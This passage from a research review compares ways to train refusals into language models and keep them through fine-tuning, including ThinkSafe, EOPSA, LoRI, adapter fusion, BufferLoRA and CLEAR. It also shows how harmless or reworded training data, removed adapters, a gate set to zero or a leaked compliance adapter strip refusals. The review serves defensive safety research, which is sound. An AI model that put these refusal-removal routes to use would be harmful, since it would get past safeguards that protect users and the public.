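where p_θ is the model in training and p is the frozen copy. If the model starts to comply, the copy shows how a model told to refuse would continue from that point. Ordinary refusal training has no examples of this kind, a gap that Qi and colleagues identified.

Lee and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3-0.6B. They also tried a variant, ThinkSafe + KL. On harmless prompts, it trains the model to match all of the frozen copy's next-token probabilities instead of only the token the copy generated.

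| Method | Safety average (lower is better) | Reasoning score | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.2% | 45.0% | – |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9% | 45.7% | 37.2 |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe + KL | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.45 |

ThinkSafe produced a safer model than GRPO in a seventh of the time and nearly matched self-distillation in a twelfth, even counting the time spent generating its data. The online methods kept slightly more reasoning ability, though the KL variant closed most of that gap. These results come only from the smallest model in the study, and self-distillation might have needed fewer hours with better tuning.

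Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, found that much of the computation in self-distillation is wasted. They had an untrained model write the first part of an answer to a harmful request, then had the copy with the instruction finish it. The longer the first part was, the less often the finished answer was safe. Feedback late in a long unsafe answer therefore comes from a copy that has stopped refusing.

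The instruction also changes the copy's style. About 8% of the tokens accounted for 80% of the divergence between the two models, and 71% of those tokens had no bearing on safety. EOPSA limits answers to 128, 256 or 1,024 tokens, choosing the longest limit at which the copy still rescues at least 75%. It then trains only at positions where the copy would turn towards caution, for example by writing "But" or "Wait" where the model would write "The". Another language model compiles the list of such words before training. On Qwen3-1.7B, this left about seven training tokens per answer, compared with 654 under ordinary self-distillation.

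Liu and colleagues retrained ThinkSafe and STAR-1 models for comparison. Each cell below lists the share of harmful requests handled safely (averaged over four benchmarks), the share of harmless requests refused, and a reasoning score that includes two programming tests, in that order.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.4 / 0.2 / 62.8 | 71.4 / 1.2 / 74.7 | 45.2 / 1.4 / 66.7 |
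| STAR-1 | 88.3 / 22.8 / 57.3 | 92.8 / 13.2 / 72.6 | 92.0 / 29.2 / 66.3 |
| ThinkSafe | 79.5 / 2.6 / 60.3 | 93.0 / 2.8 / 74.1 | 70.4 / 4.2 / 64.8 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 83.5 / 6.8 / 60.5 | 94.2 / 4.0 / 73.9 | 75.6 / 5.4 / 66.1 |
| EOPSA | 91.2 / 6.2 / 61.7 | 98.1 / 6.2 / 74.3 | 96.1 / 14.6 / 66.7 |

EOPSA was the safest method on all three models and preserved reasoning best. It also refused more harmless requests than ThinkSafe did, over three times as many on the DeepSeek model, so its safety advantage partly reflects a greater tendency to refuse.

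In the re-run, ThinkSafe again made models safer with little over-refusal, but STAR-1 was clearly safer than ThinkSafe on two of the three models. Lee and colleagues had found ThinkSafe safer on both. Which method is safer evidently depends on training details that neither group varied systematically. Models trained with ThinkSafe also lost between 0.6 and 2.5 points on reasoning. On Qwen3-1.7B, the largest loss was on HumanEval, which fell from 86.4% to 80.9%. The original experiments had not included a programming test.

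### When the same guard filters and scores

Llama Guard 3 selects ThinkSafe's training answers and also decides which test answers on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak are harmful. If it mislabels one kind of harmful answer as safe, such as a fictional story that contains working instructions, those stories can enter the training data as safe examples. Any similar stories the trained model writes during testing are then scored as safe too.

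To check whether the results depended on the guard, Lee and colleagues repeated the filtering with WildGuard. The safety average barely changed, going from 4.50% to 5.05% on Qwen3-8B and from 29.5% to 28.5% on the 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model. But they don't report changing the scorer for the harm tests, which is the main concern. Changing the filter could hardly have affected Qwen3-8B, since Llama Guard had rejected only one in 600 of its refusals. For the same reason, the filter probably didn't teach the larger models to exploit Llama Guard's weaknesses. The size of the improvement is the main uncertainty, because judges can differ widely in how many answers they label unsafe.

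*Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (SGASA) uses different judges for training and testing. The model first writes a general safety guideline from a small set of labelled harmful and harmless prompts. It revises the guideline four times using its own mistakes and keeps the version it rates best. It then answers prompts with the guideline in view. A simple rule keeps refusals to harmful prompts and answers to harmless ones, and SGASA trains a LoRA adapter on 200 examples of each kind, without the guideline.

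At test time, GPT-4o judged every answer that was not an explicit refusal. On WildJailbreak, the share of harmful prompts that Qwen3-8B handled safely rose from 48.6% to 90.0%, and on HarmBench its attack success rate fell from 63% to 41%. Human raters' scores for the WildJailbreak answers differed from the automatic scores by 6.9 points on average but gave the same ranking of the models.

SGASA causes more over-refusal than its XSTest scores reflect. The trained model answered almost as many XSTest questions as before, but the share it answered of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones fell from 96.7% to 83.3%. With the guideline in its prompt and no training, the model answered 96.2% of these prompts and handled 95.7% of harmful prompts safely. The extra refusals therefore came from training the guideline's effects into the weights, not from the guideline being too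 strict. In one example, the trained model reasoned that a harmless story was fine to write and then refused to write it. Lee and colleagues measured over-refusal only on XSTest, so ThinkSafe could have a similar problem that their tests would miss.

### Dependence on earlier safety training

Refusal steering works only if the model can already recognise harm and write a sensible refusal. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that a base model without safety training might need a teacher first. All nine models they tested had already received some safety training.

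ThinkSafe's weakest result was on the 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek model, which still answered 74.1% of StrongREJECT requests harmfully after training, down from 82.1%. This is weak evidence for the limit, because the model could refuse when asked. With the instruction in its prompt, it had written answers that passed the filter for 87% of the harmful training prompts. Teacher-written data hardly helped either, as the model still answered 77.0% of requests harmfully after STAR-1 and 76.7% after SafeChain. The shared adapter settings may have been too weak to change this model, whoever wrote the data.

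*Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (Saha, Halder and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the assumption. The researchers took four instruction-tuned models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and first removed their refusals by training LoRA adapters on 15,582 harmful questions with harmful answers. They then applied a method called Self-MOA, in which copies of the model expand and disguise harmful prompts and the model answers each one several times. Llama Guard 3 scored the answers for safety, and a second model scored them for helpfulness. The researchers turned the scores into preference pairs and trained on about 1,000 pairs at a time, giving safety 99% of the weight. Each model went through five to eight of these stages.

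On prompts designed to provoke harm, the models trained with Self-MOA scored 41.2% better for safety than the models whose refusals had been removed, and 9.4% worse for helpfulness. They were 17.1% safer than models trained by the same algorithm on about 70,000 human-labelled pairs, although they used only a sixth to an eleventh as much data. The models that scored the test answers had not scored the training answers. Human raters also found the Self-MOA models 7.9% safer than those trained on human-labelled data.

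This shows that a model can recover refusals from its own answers when outside judges score them, but not that a model with no earlier safety training could do the same. The original models had learned to refuse, and brief LoRA training on harmful answers may have suppressed that knowledge without erasing it. Self-MOA also depends less on the model's own judgement than ThinkSafe does, because it learns from the judges' scores, which separate better answers from worse ones. Saha and colleagues add that results may differ for models that still have their safety training, the kind most developers start with.

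### Later fine-tuning

Lee and colleagues did not train any of their finished models on another task, so their results don't show whether ThinkSafe's refusals last. The SGASA experiments and the main experiments on EOPSA and Self-MOA also leave out this later training. Self-MOA trains in several stages, but every stage is safety training.

The KL argument compares the training data only with the starting model, so it can't show whether the refusals would survive later training. Two guesses seem equally reasonable. Refusals in the model's own words, with reasoning that leads up to them, might be harder to remove than a memorised opening line, or later training might easily reverse a change that stays close to the starting model. Lee and colleagues have released their adapters and training data, so other researchers could test this by training a ThinkSafe model and a STAR-1 model on the same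 mathematics problems and scoring both after every epoch.

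## Adding a task after a safety adapter

One way to test whether refusals last is to train them into an adapter and then train the same adapter on an unrelated task. Zhang, You and colleagues (2025) did this in *LoRI* with Llama-3-8B, a base model. They first trained rank-32 adapters for one epoch on Saferpaca, which adds Bianchi and colleagues' 2,000 safety examples to the general Alpaca instructions. They then trained the result separately on language understanding (eight datasets of reading and common-sense questions, with about 170,000 examples), school mathematics (GSM8K) or programming. This second stage did not train the model to refuse, unlike Mou and colleagues' successive rounds, which all taught refusal.

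The safety measure is the share of requests that the model refuses from HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests in 11 categories. LoRI, the researchers' modification of LoRA, comes in a dense and a sparse version. After the first stage the scores were close:

| Method | Numbers trained | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 8.03 billion | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 84 million | 91.6% |
| LoRI, dense | 44 million | 92.8% |
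| LoRI, sparse | 4.4 million | 93.8% |

Zhang and colleagues present the scores after the second stage in a chart, not a table. They describe ordinary LoRA's loss of refusals as severe, especially after training on language understanding. Sparse LoRI kept its refusals best, and they report that it scored above the 92.8% that dense LoRI had reached with safety training alone.

They think training on language understanding reduced refusals the most because its dataset was so large. That is plausible, but the three tasks also train the model to give different kinds of answers. Many of the language-understanding questions are multiple choice, so the model may have replaced some refusals with single-letter answers like those Vishnubhotla and colleagues observed. Using a harm judge as well as counting refusals would have distinguished these from harmful answers.

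The results also omit Llama-3-8B's refusal rate before any training, so it is unclear how many of the refusals are due to the adapter. The researchers did not measure over-refusal either, which Bianchi and colleagues had found to be a problem with the same number of safety examples.

### Why a frozen A and a sparse B reduce forgetting

LoRI fills A, whose rows pick out the input directions in LoRA's correction BA, with random numbers and never trains it. The dense version trains all of B. The sparse version first trains B on the task as a trial run, finds the 10% of entries with the largest absolute values across the whole model, and records their positions in a mask M of ones and zeros. It then resets B to zero and trains again, changing only those entries. The correction is

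(B ⊙ M)A

where ⊙ is again entry-by-entry multiplication. For the second stage, LoRI switches to the task's own mask. If C is the change that task training makes, B becomes

B = B_safety + C ⊙ M_task

and every safety entry outside the task's mask keeps its value.

Freezing A matters because each row of A determines which inputs activate the matching column of B. In ordinary LoRA, task training also changes A, so even an unchanged column of B can start responding to different inputs. Freezing A may be why dense LoRI also resisted forgetting to some extent.

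Zhang and colleagues report that the masks for different tasks overlap by about 1% on average. If they mean 1% of all the entries in B, the overlap is what chance would produce, since two random masks that each cover 10% of the entries share 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of them. Training on the new task could then still change a tenth of the safety entries.

Keeping the safety entries fixed doesn't guarantee that the model will keep refusing. Suppose a safety entry adds 3 to an output coordinate that later layers turn into a refusal. Task training can't alter that entry, but it can make another entry in the same row of B add −3, which cancels it. The good result for sparse LoRI shows that this mostly didn't happen on these three tasks. A low learning rate doesn't explain the result, because the listed rate for sparse LoRI on Llama was ten times the rate for the dense version. Sparse LoRI did learn some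 tasks slightly less well than LoRA. When trained on mathematics alone, it solved 62.7% of the GSM8K problems, while LoRA solved 64.4%.

### Whether the wording of the refusals matters

The ThinkSafe experiments did not settle whether refusals in a model's natural wording last longer than a fixed, memorised refusal. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* offers some evidence. The researchers trained base models either on a fixed refusal or on answers that explain why the particular request is harmful, then fine-tuned them on harmless data. The table gives the share of answers to AdvBench requests that scored 3 or more on a harm scale from 1 to 5.

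| Model and source of safety prompts | Training answers | After safety training | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Do Not Answer | Fixed refusal | 49.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Do Not Answer | Explained | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B, SORRY-Bench | Fixed refusal | 23.9% | 86.5% |
| Mistral-7B, SORRY-Bench | Explained | 10.5% | 70.1% |

Both models ended up safer with explained answers than with fixed refusals, but most of that advantage existed before the further training began. Qwen's rate of harmful answers rose more after explained answers (29.9 points) than after fixed refusals (25.6). In a third setting, which used prompts from BeaverTails, the rate rose less after explained answers, by 25.5 points instead of 38.0. With both kinds of safety training, the models gave harmful answers to most of the requests by the end.

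The paper's explanation is that a model learns a fixed refusal much as it would learn any arbitrary sentence. Before training, the gradient for the model's output layer had a norm of 58.6 for the fixed refusal and 54.4 for an unrelated fixed string, but only 7.3 for explained answers. Training must therefore change the model a lot to produce a fixed refusal, and later training can easily reverse that change. The paper acknowledges that these measurements do not separate the effect of natural wording from the effects of text length or relevance to the request.

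### Adding separate adapters together

Task training can't overwrite a safety adapter that it never touches. A developer can train the two adapters separately and add them to the starting weights:

W′ = W + w₁ΔW_task + w₂ΔW_safety

Zhang and colleagues combined four adapters in this way, for language understanding, mathematics, programming and safety. The programming score is the share of HumanEval problems that the model solves at least once in ten attempts.

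| Adapters | Weight of each | Harmful requests refused | Language understanding | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense LoRI, each used alone | – | 92.8% | 87.3% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| LoRA, added | 0.4 | 84.4% | 85.0% | 57.8% | 22.3% |
| Dense LoRI, added | 0.4 | 86.6% | 83.2% | 55.8% | 62.2% |
| Sparse LoRI, added | 0.3 | 84.7% | 81.2% | 45.2% | 54.0% |

Each LoRI adapter in this experiment has its own random A, so the adapters respond to nearly perpendicular directions in the input. This preserved programming ability but hardly helped refusals on Llama, where dense LoRI beat LoRA by only two points. The gap was wider on Mistral-7B, where dense LoRI scored 83.8% and LoRA 75.6%. Part of the loss may come from the weights used to add the adapters, since a weight of 0.4 leaves the safety adapter at 40% of its trained strength even if the adapters barely interfere with each other.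 Zhang and colleagues judged addition too weak where safety matters most, so they turned to training in sequence.

Gudipudi, Vipparla and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters*, varied the weights. They started from Llama-2-7B-chat, which already refuses, and broke its refusals with a task adapter trained on 30 examples in which the model calls itself an "Absolutely Obedient Agent" and carries out harmless instructions. They trained a safety adapter on between 10 and 30 harmful requests, with a mixture of blunt and explanatory refusals. The combined correction was

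(1 − λ)ΔW_task + λΔW_safety

and GPT-4 rated the answers to HEx-PHI from 1 to 5. The share with the worst rating fell as λ rose:

| λ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated 5 | 44.2% | 44.0% | 40.0% | 32.9% | 2.0% |

At a weight of 0.4, the model kept its MMLU score but also refused harmless XSTest questions. Gudipudi and colleagues suggest 0.3 as a compromise, but at that weight a third of the answers still received the worst rating. The useful range is evidently narrow, and a developer would have to find it again for each pair of adapters.

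Raising λ to 0.4 also cuts the task adapter to 60% of its strength. The task adapter had caused the harm, so weakening it might have restored many of Llama's original refusals without any safety adapter. The study has no harm score for the weakened task adapter alone. Its harm rates at low λ are probably somewhat too high, because GPT-4 sometimes gave the worst rating to an answer that opened with the obedient-agent speech and then refused.

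### Removing the overlap before adding

In *Jailbreak to Protect*, Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026) consider a company that fine-tunes models on data its customers upload, some of which may contain harmful answers. The company prepares two adapters in advance. The first, BufferLoRA, makes the model comply with harmful requests. The second, ReinforceLoRA, teaches the model to refuse even while BufferLoRA is attached. ReinforceLoRA's training data include ordinary requests with helpful answers, because a model trained only on refusals learned to refuse everything.

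The company attaches BufferLoRA, freezes it and trains a third adapter on the customer's data. Harmful examples now have little left to teach, since the model already complies, so the customer's adapter absorbs less of them. The company then removes BufferLoRA and adds ReinforceLoRA, after stripping out part of its overlap with the customer's adapter:

ΔW̃_safety = (I − γQQᵀ)ΔW_safety

W_final = W + ½(ΔW_user + ΔW̃_safety)

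The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the outputs of the customer's adapter, computed from that adapter's B by QR decomposition. The constant γ sets how much of the overlap to remove. Suppose the customer's adapter can change only the first of two output coordinates and the safety adapter would add (3, 4). Before the halving, the safety adapter adds (0, 4) with γ = 1 and (1.5, 4) with γ = 0.5. Unlike LoRI, whose random A separates the inputs the adapters respond to, this method separates the outputs they change.

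Ham and colleagues tested the parts on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 1,000 customer examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest GSM8K problems. A classifier judged the model's answers to BeaverTails requests.

| BufferLoRA | ReinforceLoRA | Overlap removed | Harmful answers | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | – | 75.2% | 68.4% |
| Yes | No | – | 18.0% | 75.4% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 4.7% | 74.0% |
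| Yes | Yes | Yes | 8.4% | 77.5% |
| No | Yes | No | 9.6% | 67.3% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 21.8% | 56.6% |

With BufferLoRA, removing the overlap raised the mathematics score by 3.5 points and lowered the safety score by 3.7. Without BufferLoRA, removing it made both scores much worse. Ham and colleagues attribute this to harmful behaviour that the customer's adapter has already learned, which the projection preserves as if it were part of the task. Their explanation accounts for the extra harmful answers but not for the loss of more than ten points in mathematics.

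The method helps most when the customer's data is harmful. When all the customer's examples were harmful, 8.8% of the model's answers were harmful, compared with 81.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. When none of the examples were harmful, the figures were 8.7% and 33.0%. In that case, mixing safety examples into the customer's data did about as well (7.9%), but the mathematics score was 70.4%, compared with 76.0% for the method. These comparisons cover harm and task accuracy, but not over-refusal or the effect of adding a second customer task to the merged model.

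### Switching the safety adapter on by risk

An adapter that is always on affects harmless requests too. *CLEAR* (2026) scales the safety adapter by an estimate of how risky each prompt is. Where a layer of the frozen model would turn an input h into Wh, it now computes

h′ = (W + g(x)ΔW)h

where g(x) is a number between 0 and 1. A small neural network, called the gate, computes it from the model's internal activity at three layers while the model reads the prompt with the safety adapter off. The same value then applies to the whole answer. If the gate gives a request for a scam message 0.9 and a mathematics problem 0.05, the model uses 90% of the safety correction for the first and 5% for the second.

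The researchers trained the gate on about 262,000 WildJailbreak prompts, roughly half of them harmful. One part of the loss rewards correct classification. Another compares each unsafe prompt u with each safe prompt s in a batch and penalises the pair by

max(0, m − (g(u) − g(s)))

which is zero once the unsafe prompt's score is higher by at least a margin m. The adapter itself, of rank 8, learned only from harmful prompts with safe answers.

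| Model and method | HarmBench ASR | Harmless XSTest questions refused | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, starting model | 32.3% | 2.8% | 75.1% | 66.8% |
| LoRA, always on | 0.0% | 6.4% | 66.7% | 64.2% |
| CLEAR | 0.5% | 4.8% | 73.5% | 63.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B-it, starting model | 9.5% | 4.8% | 46.5% | 56.7% |
| LoRA, always on | 1.0% | 4.4% | 38.2% | 54.5% |
| CLEAR | 0.0% | 9.6% | 41.6% | 55.4% |

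CLEAR kept more mathematical ability than the always-on adapter on both models. But Llama's MMLU score was slightly lower with the gate than without it, and Gemma refused twice as many harmless questions as before, so the gate doesn't shut the adapter off for every harmless prompt.

Other measurements suggest that the gate may not fully explain these results. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, unsafe prompts scored on average only 0.09 higher than safe ones, yet HarmBench ASR fell from 22.5% to 0.25% and the mathematics score did not drop. The adapter must therefore have acted at similar strength on many safe and unsafe prompts, although mathematics problems may have scored lower than the safe prompts in that comparison. The average difference was larger on the 7-billion-weight model, at 0.24.

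CLEAR limits the side effects of a safety adapter, but its experiments don't include later task training. Its gate estimates a prompt's risk from the model's internal activations, which a task adapter would change even if the safety adapter stayed the same. Harmful prompts might then get low risk scores and bypass the safety correction. Computing the score with both adapters off would avoid this, because the gate would receive the same activations as in training.

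### If the user can remove the adapter

All of these designs preserve refusals only if whoever runs the model wants to keep them. Someone who holds CLEAR's files can set g to 0, which returns Llama-3-8B-Instruct to its original HarmBench ASR of 32.3%. In Gudipudi and colleagues' design, the user can drop the safety adapter and run the task adapter at full strength, in which case 44.2% of answers receive the highest harmfulness rating. How much safety remains depends on the starting model and on how the task adapter has changed it.

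Training in sequence makes the refusals less convenient to remove, because deleting the single adapter that holds them also deletes the task. With sparse LoRI, a user who knows both masks could still remove the refusals by setting the safety entries outside the task's mask to zero, and would probably keep most of the task.

In Ham and colleagues' setup, customers do not face this choice if the company keeps the weights and only answers their requests. But the company has to keep BufferLoRA from leaking. With that adapter attached, the model gave harmful answers to 88.2% of the test requests, so anyone with the same open model could use a leaked copy to remove its refusals.

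## Harmless fine-tuning of models that already refuse

In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported that ordinary, harmless training data could weaken a chat model's refusals (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*). They also found that ten harmful examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo consistently unsafe. That year, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish deliberately removed nearly all refusals from Llama 2-Chat using LoRA adapters.

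Training on harmful examples weakens refusals because each one trains the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. It isn't obvious why training on harmless examples should affect refusals, since the model already answers most of those requests.

### Learning to answer what the model would have refused

*Safety Offset Learning* offers an explanation. Suppose a model wrongly refuses to explain how to kill a computer process, and a developer trains it to answer. The training example is harmless, but it trains the model to switch from refusing to answering, just as a harmful example would. The model might learn only to answer questions about computer processes, or it might learn to refuse less in general.

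The researchers trained LoRA adapters on three instruction-tuned models, using 1,000 examples for each adapter. One dataset contained ordinary Alpaca instructions and answers. A second kept the Alpaca answers but reworded the instructions so that the model was more likely to refuse them. Llama Guard flagged none of the reworded examples as harmful. Llama-3.1-8B refused 34.2% of the reworded instructions before training and 1.9% afterwards. A third dataset, included for comparison, was openly harmful.

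The table shows average scores after 300 training steps, a little more than one pass through the data. A judge model scored each answer from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help).

| Starting model | Training data | AdvBench | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary | 1.04 | 1.68 | 1.50 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Reworded | 2.56 | 2.53 | 2.72 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmful | 4.74 | 3.54 | 3.97 |
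| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 1.13 | 1.69 | 1.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reworded | 2.82 | 2.78 | 2.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful | 4.64 | 3.46 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-4B | Reworded | 2.08 | 1.92 | 2.02 |
| Qwen3-4B | Harmful | 4.59 | 3.24 | 3.63 |

Ordinary Alpaca data barely changed the AdvBench scores, while the reworded data did perhaps half as much damage as the harmful data. The 8-billion-parameter model refused 3.0% of 200 new Alpaca requests before training on the reworded data and 3.5% after, so it had not simply broken down.

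The researchers continued some runs on the 3-billion-weight model to step 1,000, about four passes through the data. With ordinary data, the AdvBench scores stayed close to where they had started. With reworded data, they stayed high. When the researchers mixed the two kinds, harm rose sharply at some checkpoints and then partly fell back, unless reworded examples made up most of the mixture. The final AdvBench scores were:

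| Share of reworded examples | ASR | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 1.33 |
| 30% | 15% | 1.42 |
| 50% | 15% | 1.40 |
| 70% | 30% | 1.48 |
| 90% | 72% | 2.27 |
| 100% | 94% | 2.47 |

In the last row, the ASR is 94% but the average harm score is 2.47. The ASR comes from phrase matching, so it counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. If all of those answers had earned a 5, the average harm score would have been 0.94 × 5 + 0.06 × 1 = 4.76. The lower score means that the model had mostly stopped refusing but often gave answers that were of little use to someone with harmful aims.

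### Why the change spreads to harmful requests

A smaller experiment isolates the role of the initial refusals. The researchers took 100 Alpaca examples and made four versions of each instruction, which Llama-3.1-8B refused at increasing rates. They kept the answers the same and trained a separate adapter on each version of the dataset for 250 steps.

| Requests refused before training | AdvBench harm score after training |
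|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

Training on the original instructions gave a score of 1.00. The answers and the amount of training were the same for every set, so the differences must come from the wording of the requests, although each set had only one run.

Lu and colleagues' account of over-refusal suggests how this could happen. If training a model to refuse harmful requests also makes it more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble them, then training it to answer those harmless requests should make it more likely to answer harmful ones.

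But a high initial refusal rate is not enough for harmless training data to raise the ASR substantially. In another test, Llama-3.1-8B initially refused 94% of the harmless requests in one dataset and 91% in another, yet its ASR after training was 5% with the first and 69% with the second. The researchers think a predictable feature of the prompts in the first dataset triggered the refusals, so the model could learn to ignore that feature without changing how it treated other requests. This explanation fits the results, but they have no way to measure in advance whether a given dataset has such a feature.

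They also paired the reworded requests with refusals, to check that the move towards answering had caused the damage. The ASR fell to zero, but one version of the model then refused every harmless request and another refused 66.5% of them. Because the models refused so many harmless requests, this result doesn't show whether they could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and the researchers describe the control as unresolved.

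*Safety Offset Learning* proposes no remedy. Adding ordinary data helped little. The researchers mixed 1,000 reworded examples with 500 to 2,000 dialogue summaries or mathematics problems, and the attack success rate stayed at 79% or above in seven of the eight mixtures. A developer could at least count how many training requests the starting model refuses. A low count would be mildly reassuring, though a high one does not reliably predict damage. The risk seems greatest for developers trying to reduce over-refusal, since they deliberately train a model to answer harmless requests that it refuses. They should also check the resulting model on harmful requests.

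Ordinary data can also do more damage than the Alpaca results suggest. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one epoch on the 15,000 examples in Dolly. The share of AdvBench requests that it answered harmfully rose from 1.4% to 25.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from zero to 24.7%. They used far more data, a larger adapter and a higher learning rate than the Alpaca experiment did. The choice of dataset may matter too, since Fraser and colleagues found that the content of general-purpose training data affects safety scores. Counting how many Dolly requests the starting models refuse would show whether the explanation in *Safety Offset Learning* could apply here.

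### The training objective

Those experiments all used supervised fine-tuning. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared it with five alternatives, training LoRA adapters on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity. They then tested the models on StrongREJECT requests using five jailbreaks. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on GSM8K maths problems, averaged over runs of different lengths, with 95% intervals.

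| Objective | What it does | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Makes the target answer more probable | 8.5% ± 1.2 |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Favours the better answer in each pair | 9.1% ± 1.3 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | Adds a control label to prompts in training and use | 9.5% ± 1.4 |
| Inoculation prompting | Adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to some training prompts | 10.1% ± 1.4 |
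| Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) | Combines SFT with a comparison between answers | 6.8% ± 1.0 |
| KL regularisation | Penalises moving away from a reference model | 11.5% ± 1.6 |

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters much more in long runs than in short ones. With 25,000 to 50,000 training tokens, all six objectives gave similar ASRs. From about 200,000 tokens, the results diverged, and vulnerability rose fastest under SFT and DPO. At 800,000 tokens, ORPO had a slightly lower ASR than inoculation prompting (8.7% against 9.3%) but solved far fewer of the mathematics problems (60.0% against 73.5%).

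ORPO's loss, in the form they give, is

L = L_SFT − λ log σ( log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x) )

where y⁺ is the better answer, y⁻ the worse one, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The second term shrinks as the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one. Some of the worse answers were unsafe, so ORPO and DPO both received information about safety that SFT did not. The extra information can't be the whole reason for ORPO's low ASR, because DPO had it too and did no better than SFT.

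The averages in the table support only part of the conclusion. KL regularisation has the highest ASR and SFT the second lowest, although Vennemeyer and colleagues credit KL regularisation with slowing the growth of vulnerability. Averaging over short and long runs could hide an advantage in the long ones, but KL regularisation must then have done worse than SFT in some of the others. On the three subjects other than mathematics, every average lies between 10.8% and 12.4%, and the intervals overlap. The evidence that ORPO protects refusals is therefore strongest for mathematics, and the evidence for KL regularisation is weak.

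In long runs, SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting also had the side effect of making models endorse more statements associated with narcissism, manipulation and psychopathy. ORPO and KL regularisation had no statistically significant effect of this kind.

### The language of the training data

Fine-tuning on the same harmless content can have different effects in different languages. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, had a Gemini model write 1,000 English examples in the style of Dolly and translate them into eight other languages. They trained LoRA adapters for one epoch on six small instruction-tuned models, with three random seeds per language. They tested each fine-tuned model on SORRY-Bench in English and in the language of its training data. Native speakers corrected the translated test requests, and another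 model translated the answers back into English for the judge.

The table shows how often three of the models complied with harmful requests before and after training.

| Starting model | Training language | English requests | Requests in the training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | – |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
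| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

Training in Hindi made Llama comply more often with harmful requests in English and less often with those in Hindi. Qwen complied with fewer harmful requests in every case, but also with fewer harmless ones, so Hawkins and colleagues suspect that training had damaged the model. After five epochs, compliance frequently fell to zero across the models they tested, probably for the same reason.

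Testing only in English can mislead. After training in other languages, the 4-billion-weight Gemma model generally complied with fewer harmful requests in English. But after training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many in Portuguese as before training. A developer who trained it for Portuguese speakers and tested it only in English would probably have concluded that it had become safer.

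Poor translation doesn't explain most of these differences. Native speakers judged 17% of the sampled Irish training data inaccurate, but no more than 2% of the sample for any other language. Adapter strength explains some of the differences. The main runs used a large scaling ratio, α/r = 8. When Hawkins and colleagues reduced it to 2, the English-trained Gemma-3-1B complied with 44.1% of English requests instead of 65.5%, still well above its starting rate. In a few runs on larger models, compliance with English requests rose in Llama-3.1-8B, more after English training than after Hindi, and fell in Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion weights.

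### Erased or suppressed?

A model that has stopped refusing may have lost the ability to refuse, or something else may be overriding that ability. Removing a LoRA task adapter brings the original refusals back, so this distinction applies only while the adapter is in use. If the adapter only suppresses refusals, a developer might easily restore them without giving up the new task.

Bach and colleagues argue that fine-tuning suppresses refusals. They computed the loss on each of a set of texts before and after training, then measured the correlation between the two sets of losses:

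r = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √( Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σᵢ (bᵢ − b̄)² )

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the losses on text i before and after training, and ā and b̄ are their averages. For Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, r was 0.995 on harmful instructions from HEx-PHI, compared with 0.550 on Dolly and 0.510 on Alpaca. Full fine-tuning gave a similar pattern. They also changed the weights slightly in two directions and mapped the resulting loss. Training changed the shape of this map much less for harmful text than for general text. From this they infer that refusals had shifted to less influential parts of the weights.

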